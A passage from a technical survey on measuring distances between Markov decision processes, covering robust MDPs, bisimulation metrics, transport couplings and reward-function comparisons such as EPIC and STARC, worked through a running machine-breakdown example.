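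If nature sees both the current state and the action, links between actions or states no longer constrain it. The best guaranteed return is then the same as if nature made a fixed choice from the smallest state-action rectangular set containing the original set, so the buttons guarantee only 0. If nature sees the state but not the action, links within a state still constrain it, and the buttons still guarantee 2.37. In both cases a best policy needs no memory.

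Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that nature gains nothing from choosing again at every step if the set is rectangular by state-action pair. This is because nature faces an ordinary MDP against a policy without memory, and one fixed choice per state is already as good as any plan that varies over time. Nature also gains nothing if the set is convex and rectangular by state, as long as it can't see the action before it chooses. Changing the choice helps nature in the two-button set because that set isn't convex.

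Without rectangularity, letting nature change the transition probabilities over time can greatly lower the worst-case return, even for a fixed policy. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process moves between two states and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. Nature chooses a probability λ, and the process moves to the first state with probability λ from either state. If nature must keep the same λ at every step, the lowest return at γ = 0.9, starting in the first state, is 4.99, when λ is about 0.47. If nature may change λ at every step, it alternates between 0 and 1 so that the process never stays where it is, and the return is 0.

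Random changes to p lower the return less than adversarial ones. If p is drawn once, with equal odds of 0 and 0.1, fast returns 7.63 on average. If p is redrawn at every step, fast averages 6.90, the same as at a constant p of 0.05. Grand-Clément generalizes this to problems in which the distribution of the transition probabilities is itself uncertain. If the probabilities are redrawn at every step and independently across states, only their averages affect the expected return, and the problem becomes a robust MDP over the set of possible averages.

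A modeller therefore has to decide whether the unknown quantity stays constant. A manufacturing defect in a machine stays the same, at least for a while, and a policy can learn about it, but traffic and weather often change. If the wind can turn before every crossing, the ferry may meet a headwind each time, and its exact worst-case return is 5.

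## How can MDPs with different states be compared?

The distances between MDPs described so far compare transition probabilities state by state, so they can't compare a simulator with a real machine that has a state the simulator lacks, such as Overheated. An alternative is to count two states as close if they give similar rewards now and lead to similar states later, even if they belong to different MDPs.

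### Exactly equivalent states

The strictest version of this idea is bisimulation, which comes from concurrency theory, the study of programs that run at the same time. Two programs are bisimilar if each can match every step the other takes. Givan, Dean and Greig adapted bisimulation to MDPs in 2003. Two states of an MDP are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states.

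The definition refers to itself, but an algorithm can still find the classes. It starts with all states in one class, separates those with different rewards, and then keeps separating states that differ in their probability of moving into some class. When no states are left to separate, each class becomes one state of a smaller MDP with the same optimal values. The computation grows as the number of actions times the cube of the number of states.

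Suppose a workshop has machines A and B, each with its own Up state, and both share the state Down. If the action fast sends either machine to Down with probability 0.1, the two Up states are bisimilar. If the probability for B is 0.1001, they are not, although always choosing fast gives a return of 5.263 on A and 5.261 on B. Estimated probabilities almost never match exactly, so in practice exact bisimulation merges very few states.

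*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) shows how fragile bisimilarity is, using an example with four states and a single action. If no state gives a reward, all four are bisimilar. If one state gives any reward, however small, that state is no longer bisimilar to the others, and two of the others are bisimilar only if they reach it with exactly the same probability.

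### From equivalence to distance

Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question of whether two states are bisimilar with a distance between them. They wanted a pseudometric, which is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and is zero from any state to itself, but may also be zero between different states. They required the distance to be zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. They also required it to vary smoothly with the rewards and probabilities, which rules out a distance of 0 for bisimilar states and 1 for all others, since that would be as sensitive to small changes as bisimulation.

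The optimal values of two states s and s′ differ by at most

max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ |Σ (P(x | s, a) − P(x | s′, a)) V*(x)| ],

where V* is the optimal value function. The sum depends on how far apart the next states are in value. A Wasserstein distance would bound it, given a suitable cost of moving probability from one state to another. Ferns and colleagues use the distance they are defining as that cost:

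d(s, s′) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W( P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a); d ) ].

Here W(P, Q; d) is the Wasserstein distance between P and Q when d(x, y) is the distance for moving mass from x to y. This also determines the distance between Up and Down, which had no obvious value.

The circular definition has exactly one solution, for the same reason the robust Bellman equation does. Repeated sweeps that start from a distance of zero everywhere converge to it. After one sweep the distance measures differences in immediate reward, and after n sweeps it measures differences that appear within n steps.

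The 2004 paper suggests weights of 1 − γ for the rewards and γ for the transitions, which keep distances between 0 and 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, by the same researchers, drops the weight on rewards. The examples here also drop it, so that distances are in the same units as returns.

### Why the distance bounds the optimal value

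The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states. To see why, let Vₙ and dₙ be the values and distances after n sweeps, both starting from zero, and suppose that |Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(y)| ≤ dₙ(x, y) for every pair of states. For a fixed action, a transport plan moves the next-state distribution of s onto that of s′ by pairing each bit of probability at some x with an equal bit at some y. Take the plan with the smallest average dₙ(x, y) over its pairs. The difference between the two expected next-state values is the average of Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(y) over the same pairs, so it is at most that smallest average.

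After discounting this cost and adding the difference in rewards, the values of the action in s and s′ differ by at most dₙ₊₁(s, s′). This holds for every action, so the values of the best actions can't differ by more either. The inequality therefore carries over from each sweep to the next, and in the limit

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

This distance takes a long time to compute because every sweep solves a transport problem for each action and each pair of states. The total work grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. Ferns and colleagues also tried a second distance, which they computed by finding the exact bisimulation classes and then applying total variation distance to them, with no recursion. In tests on a 5 × 5 grid, the second distance was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute.

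However, the shortcut brings back much of the fragility. When Ferns and colleagues merged nearby states of the grid at a high discount factor, a small increase in the tolerance changed the result from no merging to a single state. The workshop example shows why this happens. Drop probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1001 put the two Up states in different classes, so the shortcut gives a distance of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the recursive distance on the same scale is 0.0003.

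### States that belong to different MDPs

The definition also applies when s and s′ belong to different MDPs, in which case the transport plan pairs the next states of one MDP with those of the other. In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, Castro and Precup (2010) used such distances to decide which actions to transfer from a small task's policy to a larger task.

Take the machine with p = 0 as one MDP and the machine with p = 0.1 as the other. If the first is Up and the second is Down, their rewards under fast differ by 1 at every step for ever, so the distance is 10. If both are Up and the operator chooses fast, the first stays Up and the second drops with probability 0.1. The transport plan therefore pairs Up with Up for 0.9 of the mass and Up with Down for the rest. If d is the distance between the two Up states, then

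d = 0.9(0.9d + 0.1 × 10) = 0.81d + 0.9,

which gives d = 4.74. Slow contributes only 0.9d, so fast determines the maximum.

| State with p = 0 | State with p = 0.1 | Distance | Gap in optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 4.74 | 3 |
| Up | Down | 10 | 10 |
| Down | Up | 7 | 7 |
| Down | Down | 0 | 0 |

The distance between the Up states equals the value that a policy of always choosing fast loses when p rises from 0 to 0.1. The optimal value falls by only 3, because the operator can switch to slow.

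Castro and Precup call bisimulation metrics pessimistic because they take the maximum over all actions, including those that no good policy would take. Suppose a third action, kicking the machine, gives no reward, does nothing to the first machine and breaks the second. The distance between the Up states is then 9, although no good policy would use this action and the optimal values still differ by 3. Castro and Precup propose less pessimistic variants and report that these transfer actions better. Another remedy is to compare states under one fixed policy. The distance between the Up states is then 4.74 under the always-fast policy and 0 under the always-slow policy, but each distance bounds only the difference in that policy's return.

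The metric can also handle the overheating machine. Suppose fast now leads to Overheated with probability 0.1, and an overheated machine gives no reward for one step and then returns to Up. Compared with the simulator in which p = 0, the distances are:

- 0.83 between the two Up states;
- 1.74 between the simulator's Up and Overheated;
- 8.26 between the simulator's Down and Overheated.

Overheated is therefore much closer to Up than to Down, even though, like Down, it gives no immediate reward. Always fast is still the best policy and returns 9.17, 0.83 less than in the simulator, so the bound is exact here.

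### From states to whole MDPs

A single distance between two MDPs has to combine the distances between their states. *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) proposes two ways to do this. One is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any state in either MDP to the nearest state in the other. For the machine, each Down state is at distance 0 from its nearest state in the other MDP and each Up state is at distance 4.74, so the Hausdorff distance is 4.74.

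Their other proposal treats each set of states as a distribution and uses the Wasserstein distance between the two. If every state has equal weight, the distance for the machine is 2.37. This is less than the gap of 3 between the optimal values of the Up states, so this kind of average doesn't bound the change in value from a particular starting state.

The Hausdorff distance has the opposite weakness, because a single odd state can determine it. If the second machine's model includes a state that gives a penalty of 1 at every step forever, the Hausdorff distance rises to 10, even if the machine can never enter that state. Pérez instead uses the distance between the two initial states as the distance between the MDPs, so states that the process cannot reach have no effect.

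### What holds between any two MDPs

Early users of the metric across MDPs did not prove that it still behaves like a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, supply the proofs. Write d₁₂(s, s′) for the distance from state s of MDP 1 to state s′ of MDP 2. The distance is symmetric, so d₁₂(s, s′) = d₂₁(s′, s), and for any state s″ of a third MDP

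d₁₂(s, s′) ≤ d₁₃(s, s″) + d₃₂(s″, s′).

The proof of the triangle inequality joins two transport plans. If one plan moves mass from x to z and the other moves it from z to y, together they move it from x to y at no more than the combined transport cost. An engineer can therefore add up errors from separate sources. If a coarse simulator is within 0.5 of a detailed one, and the detailed one is within 0.8 of the real machine, the coarse one is within 1.3 of the machine. By the same argument, if every state is within σ of the state that represents it, merging states changes no optimal value by more than σ/(1 − γ), which is half an earlier bound.

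When two MDPs do share their states, total variation distance bounds the new metric. Let R̄ be the largest difference between a reward in one MDP and a reward for the same action in the other, in any pair of states. Then no state is farther from its counterpart than

1/(1 − γ) × max over s and a of [ |r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a)| + γR̄/(1 − γ) × TV(s, a) ],

where TV(s, a) is the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions. The proof uses a simple transport plan that leaves the shared mass where it is and moves the rest, at a cost of at most R̄/(1 − γ) per unit.

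For the machine, the bound is 10 × 9 × 0.1 = 9, while the true distance is 4.74. The simulation lemma also gives 9, and both bounds are too high for the same reason.

Through this bound, Tao and colleagues also calculate how much data an estimate of the metric needs. With S states, the number of samples for each state and action is

ln(2/α) γ²R̄²S² / (2ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − α. Estimating the distance between two versions of the machine to within 1 at 95% confidence would take about 60,000 samples of each action in each state. Even that is slightly too few, because the derivation covers one estimated probability at a time. A standard correction for all 16 probabilities raises the number to about 105,000. By contrast, 62 trials without a drop are enough to show that slow is not the robust choice. Bounds of this kind cover the worst possible MDP, so the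 actual error is usually much smaller.

### Transferring a policy

Suppose an operator has a policy π for MDP 1 and wants to use it in MDP 2. A map f assigns to each state s′ of MDP 2 a state f(s′) of MDP 1, and the operator does in s′ whatever π does in f(s′). Tao and colleagues prove that the regret of the transferred policy, from any state, is at most

2/(1 − γ) × max over s′ of d₁₂(f(s′), s′) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × (largest regret of π in MDP 1).

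If π is optimal in MDP 1, the second term is zero and only the first remains. Let D be the largest distance between a state and the state f maps it to. The value of the action that π takes differs by at most D between the two MDPs, and so does the optimal value. So in MDP 2, taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards loses at most 2D of value. The policy may lose this much at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2D/(1 − γ), which is the first term.

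When the policy "always fast" is transferred from the machine with p = 0 to the one with p = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 2 × 4.74/0.1 = 94.7, although no return exceeds 10. The actual loss is 1.74. When the real machine can overheat, the simulator state nearest to Overheated is Up. The bound is then 34.9, but the actual loss is zero because fast is the best action in both MDPs.

Tao and colleagues tested the bound on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials for each discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9. The regret never exceeded the bound. Song and colleagues' measure did not bound the regret, though it may still be useful for ranking tasks by similarity.

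In later trials at discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the regret also never exceeded 2D, even without dividing by 1 − γ. Nobody has proved that this always holds. If it does, the bound for the machine falls to 9.47, which equals the bound of 2B obtained earlier by comparing returns directly.

### Actions that don't correspond

The metric so far compares each action only with the action of the same name. Suppose two identical machines have p = 0, but the button labels on one are swapped. Pressing the same label on both then gives rewards that differ by 0.3 at every step, so the distance is 3 even though only the labels differ.

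Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, removed this restriction within a single MDP by letting the metric match different actions. They proved that the result bounds the difference in optimal values more tightly than the earlier metrics. In December 2025, Tao, Xu and You extended this to two MDPs in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*. For a state-action pair in each MDP, let

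δ((s, a), (s′, a′)) = |r₁(s, a) − r₂(s′, a′)| + γ W( P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a′); d ).

The distance between s and s′ is then the Hausdorff distance between their sets of actions, which is the largest δ between an action in either state and its closest match in the other. The machines with swapped labels are now at distance 0. The distance between p = 0 and p = 0.1 remains 4.74, because the closest match for fast at p = 0.1 is still fast at p = 0.

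The two MDPs may now have different numbers of actions as well as states. To transfer a policy, the operator also uses a map g from actions of MDP 1 to actions of MDP 2. This adds a term to the regret bound for how badly the actions match under g. If g always picks the closest action, the bound takes the same form as before, with the new distance. In the trials on random MDPs, the new bound was tighter than the earlier one, most clearly at high discount factors.

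Tao and colleagues also give a procedure for comparing a known simulator with a real system known only through data. It keeps the real states with enough observations, estimates their rewards and transitions, and drops observed transitions that lead outside this set. It then expands the simulator's set to include every state reachable from that set, and computes the metric between the two sets. The result does not cover real states with few observations, which may include the dangerous ones.

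Computing the metric directly between the MDPs also saves work. An older method combined both MDPs into one large MDP and compared all of its states with each other. With 100 states in each MDP, the older method makes 200 × 200 = 40,000 comparisons, while the direct method makes 100 × 100 = 10,000.

### Running two processes side by side

Once a policy is fixed, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process in which each state determines the probabilities of the next. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) proves that the bisimulation distance between two such chains equals the optimal transport distance between them.

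The transport distance between two chains is the lowest expected sum, over all couplings, of the discounted differences between their rewards at each step. A coupling runs both chains together, with each keeping its own probabilities. Their random moves may depend on each other, as long as neither chain's moves depend on the other's future.

For example, always fast at p = 0.05 can be compared with always fast at p = 0.1. If the machines break down independently, the expected charge is 3.48. A better coupling makes the second machine break down whenever the first does, so the first is never Down while the second is still Up. This reduces the expected charge to 1.63, the difference between the two returns (6.90 and 5.26), and no coupling can reduce it further. The bisimulation metric therefore measures the difference that remains between two processes when their random outcomes are matched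 as closely as possible.

The identity also lets researchers use algorithms from optimal transport. Calo and colleagues write the problem as a linear program whose variables are the discounted frequencies with which each pair of moves occurs together. Adding an entropy term lets them replace exact transport problems with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which repeatedly rescales a table. The full method takes about as much computation as running Sinkhorn's algorithm once for every pair of states. The method applies to Markov chains, so using it on an MDP requires fixing a policy first.

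### A distance that is a worst-case return

With actions in play, the computation becomes a contest. The maximum in the definition picks the action that separates the two states most, and the transport plan then keeps them as close together as it can. In April 2026 Pérez turned this into a robust MDP, built as follows:

- its states are pairs (s, s′) of states of the original MDP;
- its actions are the original actions;
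- its reward is (1 − γ)|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)|;
- its uncertainty set for a pair and an action contains every coupling of the two next-state distributions.

A coupling is a probability distribution over pairs of next states, so it can serve as a transition in an MDP whose states are pairs. The set of couplings is rectangular by state-action pair, and the robust Bellman equation for this MDP is the definition of the bisimulation metric with Ferns and colleagues' weights. The best worst-case return from (s, s′) is therefore the distance between s and s′. For the two versions of the machine, this distance is 0.474, or 4.74 without the weight.

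As a result, any algorithm for robust MDPs can compute the metric. Pérez compared robust value iteration, which corresponds to the usual sweeps, with robust policy iteration. The comparison used a discount factor of 0.9 on Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a character crosses a grid of ice with holes in it.

| Map | Pairs of states | Value iteration | Policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
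| 5 × 5 | 625 | 333 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 10 × 10 | 10,000 | 5,298 seconds | 392 seconds |
| 20 × 20 | 160,000 | stopped after two hours | ran out of memory |

Policy iteration was 22 times faster on the small map and 13 times faster on the medium one. It needed about 7 or 8 rounds, compared with 143 sweeps, and a test that discards hopeless actions early saved another fifth of the time. But because each round solves one very large linear program, policy iteration ran out of memory on the largest map, which has only 400 states. Exact computation is therefore still limited to small problems.

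### Other measures of similarity

Bisimulation metrics are one of many ways to measure the similarity of MDPs. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides these measures into model-based ones, which compare the MDPs themselves, and performance-based ones, which compare how well a learner performs in them. The paper focuses on transfer learning, which reuses knowledge from a source task to learn a target task faster. A measure used for this only has to rank the candidate sources correctly, so many of the "metrics" in this literature are not distances in the mathematical sense.

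Compliance, for example, is the average probability that the source MDP would have produced the transitions observed in the target. Suppose the source is the machine with p = 0.1 and the data come from always choosing fast. The average is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 if the target also has p = 0.1, but 0.9 if the target has p = 0. So by this measure the source is more similar to a machine that never breaks than to an exact copy of itself.

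Other measures turn each MDP into a graph and compare the graphs. Wang, Dong and Shao, in *Measuring Structural Similarities in Finite MDPs* (2019), link states to actions and actions to the states they lead to. States are similar if their actions are similar, and actions are similar if they lead to similar states. They prove that their measure is a metric for states and a pseudometric for actions.

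Banse, Renganathan and Jungers (2024), in *A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning*, compare whole sequences of states under chosen policies. Two sequences that first differ at step k are 2⁻ᵏ apart. The distance between two MDPs is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of sequences, based on these distances between individual sequences. Stopping after N steps changes it by at most 2⁻ᴺ. For the always-fast policy at p = 0 and p = 0.1, the distance is 0.09. Because the measure leaves out rewards, the distance would still be 0.09 if Down gave the same reward as Up and a breakdown did no harm.

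Banse and colleagues tested this distance on a 10 × 10 target grid in which a move goes in the chosen direction with probability 1/2. They measured how much knowledge from each of 100 source grids, which differed only in this probability, improved initial performance in the target. Sources with a probability of at least 1/2 always helped. Among the others, a smaller distance corresponded to better initial performance. However, since only the probability varied, any measure that tracked it would probably have done as well.

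Performance-based measures compare learned values or policies, or measure how much a source task speeds up learning in the target task. Visús and colleagues consider this measured gain the best indicator of similarity, but it can't help choose a source because it is known only after an agent has learned the target task. Some methods partly avoid this problem by trying several sources for a few episodes each while learning the target.

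| Measure | A true metric? | Does the target need solving first? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation metric, including between two MDPs | pseudometric | no | a transport problem for each pair of states and each action, in every sweep |
| Hausdorff distance between MDPs | pseudometric | no | the same, plus a search for nearest states |
| Compliance | no | no | a model of the source and one pass over the target's data |
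| Graph similarity (Wang and colleagues) | yes for states, pseudometric for actions | no | repeated comparison of pairs of states and pairs of actions |
| Cantor-Kantorovich | only between distributions of sequences, under fixed policies | no, but the test used the source's best policy | up to Sᴺ sequences for S states and N steps |
| Similarity of learned policies or values | depends on the comparison | yes, at least partly | learning in both tasks |
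| Gain from transfer | no | yes, or during learning | learning with and without transfer |

The two families can give different results even on the machine. The bisimulation distance between the Up states at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 is 4.58, almost as large as the 4.74 between those at p = 0 and p = 0.1. But slow is the best policy at both 0.1 and 0.5, so transferring it loses nothing, whereas transferring fast from p = 0 to p = 0.1 loses 1.74. Visús and colleagues conclude that there is probably no single best measure, and that the choice should depend on what someone wants to transfer and how much they know about the target beforehand.

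## How far apart are two reward functions?

Two MDPs may share their states, actions and transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards. This happens whenever designers use a learned or hand-written reward in place of the one they intended. For many tasks nobody can write down the intended reward, so designers infer a reward from demonstrations, or from people's choices between recorded attempts at the task, and train a policy on it.

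Researchers usually check a learned reward function by watching the policy trained on it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that the policy may do badly because training went wrong, even though the reward is right, or do well even though the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The policy still goes to A, so the error appears only when A becomes unreachable and the policy heads for C. Comparing the learned reward directly with the user's true reward could catch the error earlier.

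### Why subtracting rewards misleads

One measure that Visús and colleagues list is the mean squared difference between corresponding rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 gives a function that is far from the original by this measure, even though it ranks policies the same way. Conversely, multiplying the original rewards by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are almost equal by this measure but rank all policies in opposite order.

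The machine with p = 0 shows the same problem. Raising the reward for slow from 0.7 to 1.1 changes one number by 0.4, but slow now returns more than fast, 11 compared with 10.

Much larger changes can be harmless. Potential shaping takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replaces the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole run, the γΦ(s₁) added at the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, so every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount.

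If Φ is 10 for Up and 0 for Down, each step that keeps the machine in Up earns 1 less, and each breakdown earns 10 less. Fast now earns a reward of 0 while the machine runs and −9 when it breaks, so the reward function penalizes breakdowns instead of rewarding output. At p = 0.1, fast returns −4.74 and slow returns −3. Both returns are 10 lower than before, so slow is still ahead by 1.74.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies for any transition probabilities. Any other added term changes the optimal policies for some reward and some transition probabilities. Designers use shaping to speed up learning. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that adding arbitrary terms to the reward may lead the agent to exploit the extra reward and neglect the task.

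Shaping does affect comparisons between different starting states. Under always slow, the original return is 7 from Up and 0 from Down. After shaping, the returns are −3 and 0. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that whenever two starting distributions differ, some shaping can reverse the order of their returns. This is harmless when choosing a policy, because the choice doesn't affect the starting state, but not when comparing recorded episodes that began in different states.

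*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed transitions and a fixed starting distribution, an expert's demonstrations identify a reward function only up to shaping and changes in situations the expert never encounters. A useful distance between reward functions should therefore ignore shaping.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues' distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first puts each reward function into a canonical form, which is the same for all its shaped versions. Fix a distribution over states and one over actions. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving s, with the action and the next state drawn from these distributions, and let m̄ be the average of m over states. The canonical form is

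C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

Raising Φ(s) lowers both m(s) and every reward for leaving s, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. Adding γm(s′) cancels the effect of Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant shift. The table applies this calculation to the machine, with all states and actions equally likely.

| Step | Reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
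|---|---|---|---|
| Up, fast, stays Up | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Up, fast, drops to Down | 1 | −9 | −0.23 |
| Up, slow, stays Up | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.23 |
| Up, slow, drops to Down | 0.7 | −9.3 | −0.53 |
| Down, returns to Up | 0 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Down, stays Down | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |

The table includes steps that the machine never takes, such as returning from Down to Up. Gleave and colleagues include them because a step that is impossible in training may be possible later.

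The second stage draws steps from a "coverage distribution" and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect positive correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so rescaling a reward doesn't change the distance. If all the steps are equally likely, the machine with a reward of 0.7 for slow is at distance 0.17 from the one with 1.1.

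If the reward depends only on the next state, the canonical form just subtracts a constant, and EPIC reduces to the correlation between the raw rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare true rewards with rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text.

EPIC comes with a regret bound. Let π_A and π_B be optimal for the rewards R_A and R_B in the same MDP. Judged by R_A, using π_B instead of π_A loses at most

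16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K must be large enough that neither policy, at any time, makes a step more than K times as likely as it is under the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, as long as K is finite.

For the machine with rewards of 0.7 and 1.1 for slow, K is 8 and the bound exceeds 100, while the actual loss at p = 0 is 3. The theorem is more useful for showing that the loss goes to zero as the EPIC distance does.

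### EPIC in tests

Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid. Both have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but if the agent may slip, one of them makes it worthwhile to keep away from a cliff. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, although watching trained policies on the grid without slipping would suggest that the rewards are equivalent.

Another experiment compared EPIC with two baselines on a task where an agent moves along a line towards a target. For rewards that differ only by shaping, EPIC gave a distance below 0.001. The first baseline, which correlates the returns of whole episodes, gave 0.56 because the episodes had different starting states. The second, which searches for the nearest equivalent reward, gave 0.58 because the search was inexact. That search took 31 hours, while a rough EPIC estimate took 17 seconds.

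In a maze task, researchers learned rewards by four methods and trained new policies on each learned reward. The coverage distribution came from random behaviour, an expert, or a mixture of the two. The test maze had its wall in a different place.

| Reward used in training | EPIC distance, random | Expert | Mixture | True return, training maze | True return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
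| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

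For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return in both mazes. The method that infers rewards from demonstrations trains a policy at the same time, and those policies reached a return of about −5 in the training maze. Their performance would have suggested that the rewards were fine, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the distance misleadingly small. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert behaviour rarely reach that spot, so the distance is tiny when measured on either, and only the mixture reveals the error. Training searches for high-reward spots like this one, so a small distance is reassuring only if the coverage distribution includes the places that training might find.

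### STARC: use the transitions

The EPIC distance of 0.17 between the two machine rewards seems too small, since they rank fast and slow in opposite orders at p = 0. The distance is small because it also counts steps that never occur. If both rewards gave 1,000 for the impossible step from Down to Up, the distance would fall almost to 0, but they would still rank fast and slow in opposite orders.

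Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), who introduced the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) family of distances, make a more general objection to EPIC. EPIC bounds the loss relative to the size of the rewards, but that size can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same return. They argue for comparing the loss with the gap between the best and worst attainable returns instead. They also prove that the EPIC distance can be positive for two rewards that order all policies identically in every MDP.

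STARC distances depend on the transition probabilities, so they can also ignore how reward is distributed across next states when the expected reward is the same. For example, if the action fast breaks the machine with probability 0.1, a reward of 1 every time is equivalent to a reward of 10 for a breakdown and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that two rewards order all policies identically in a given MDP exactly when they differ only by positive rescaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution.

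A STARC distance takes three steps. The first removes shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix any policy, such as choosing actions at random, compute its value function V under the reward in question, and set

c(R)(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] − V(s).

The first step calculates the gain from taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following that policy from the start. The second step divides the result by its overall size to remove scale. The third measures a distance between the two standardised rewards, such as the straight-line distance, which lies between 0 and 2.

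At p = 0 the machine never leaves Up, so only the entries for fast and slow matter. With a reward of 0.7 for slow, these entries are 0.15 for fast and −0.15 for slow. With a reward of 1.1, they are −0.05 and 0.05. Dividing each pair by its size makes the two pairs opposites, so the distance is 2. At p = 0.1, slow is better under both rewards, and both rank all policies in the same order, so the distance is 0. EPIC gives 0.17 at both values of p.

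### Bounds from above and below

Write J₁ and J₂ for the return under the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where d is the STARC distance. In words, if someone who trusts the second reward moves from π₁ to π₂, the loss under the first is at most proportional to d. This covers every pair of policies, not just optimal ones, so it also applies when training stops early. (The worst case here is over pairs of policies in one MDP, whereas the minimax regret rule takes it over MDPs.) The proof applies the earlier argument for 2B to the standardised rewards.

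STARC distances also give a lower bound on the loss. There is a constant L > 0 such that, for any two reward functions at distance d, some pair of policies has a loss of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d. So a large distance means that some change of policy that looks like an improvement is actually harmful. Any two distances with both the upper and lower bounds differ by at most constant factors, and in that sense STARC can't be improved on.

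The constants depend on the MDP, however, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that U is small or L is large, so a distance of 0.1 can't be converted into a percentage of lost return without further calculation. The lower bound is possible only because the MDP is fixed. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound for all MDPs, because all policies have the same return in an MDP where actions have no effect.

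Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, and correlated each measure with the regret of optimal policies. With straight-line distance, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for STARC and 0.782 for DARD, a 2022 modification of EPIC that uses the transition probabilities but has no proven regret bound. Replacing straight-line distance with the sum of absolute differences raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm mattered far more for EPIC's canonical form. Pairing it with largest-difference norms lowered the correlation to 0.052.

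STARC has also been tested on Reacher, a simulated arm with continuous states. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The order is right, but the shaped copy should be at distance 0. Sampling noise probably inflates the estimates, because the formula sums absolute values and so positive and negative errors can't cancel. In a large environment, STARC can rank candidate rewards, but its estimates are too noisy to use in the regret bound.

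### When most steps are missing from the data

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) examines a practical weakness of EPIC and DARD. The averages in their canonical forms can include rewards for transitions that nobody has observed, and shaping then no longer cancels properly. For example, a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps from one cell to another, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. STARC avoids some of this problem, but it needs a value function. Computing one can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

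Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the canonical form so that uneven samples distort it less. They tested it in seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records. In one test, they inferred rewards from agents' behaviour and used the distances to identify which agent each reward came from. SRRD put rewards from the same agent closer together, and those from different agents further apart, than the older distances did.

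### When the transitions change as well

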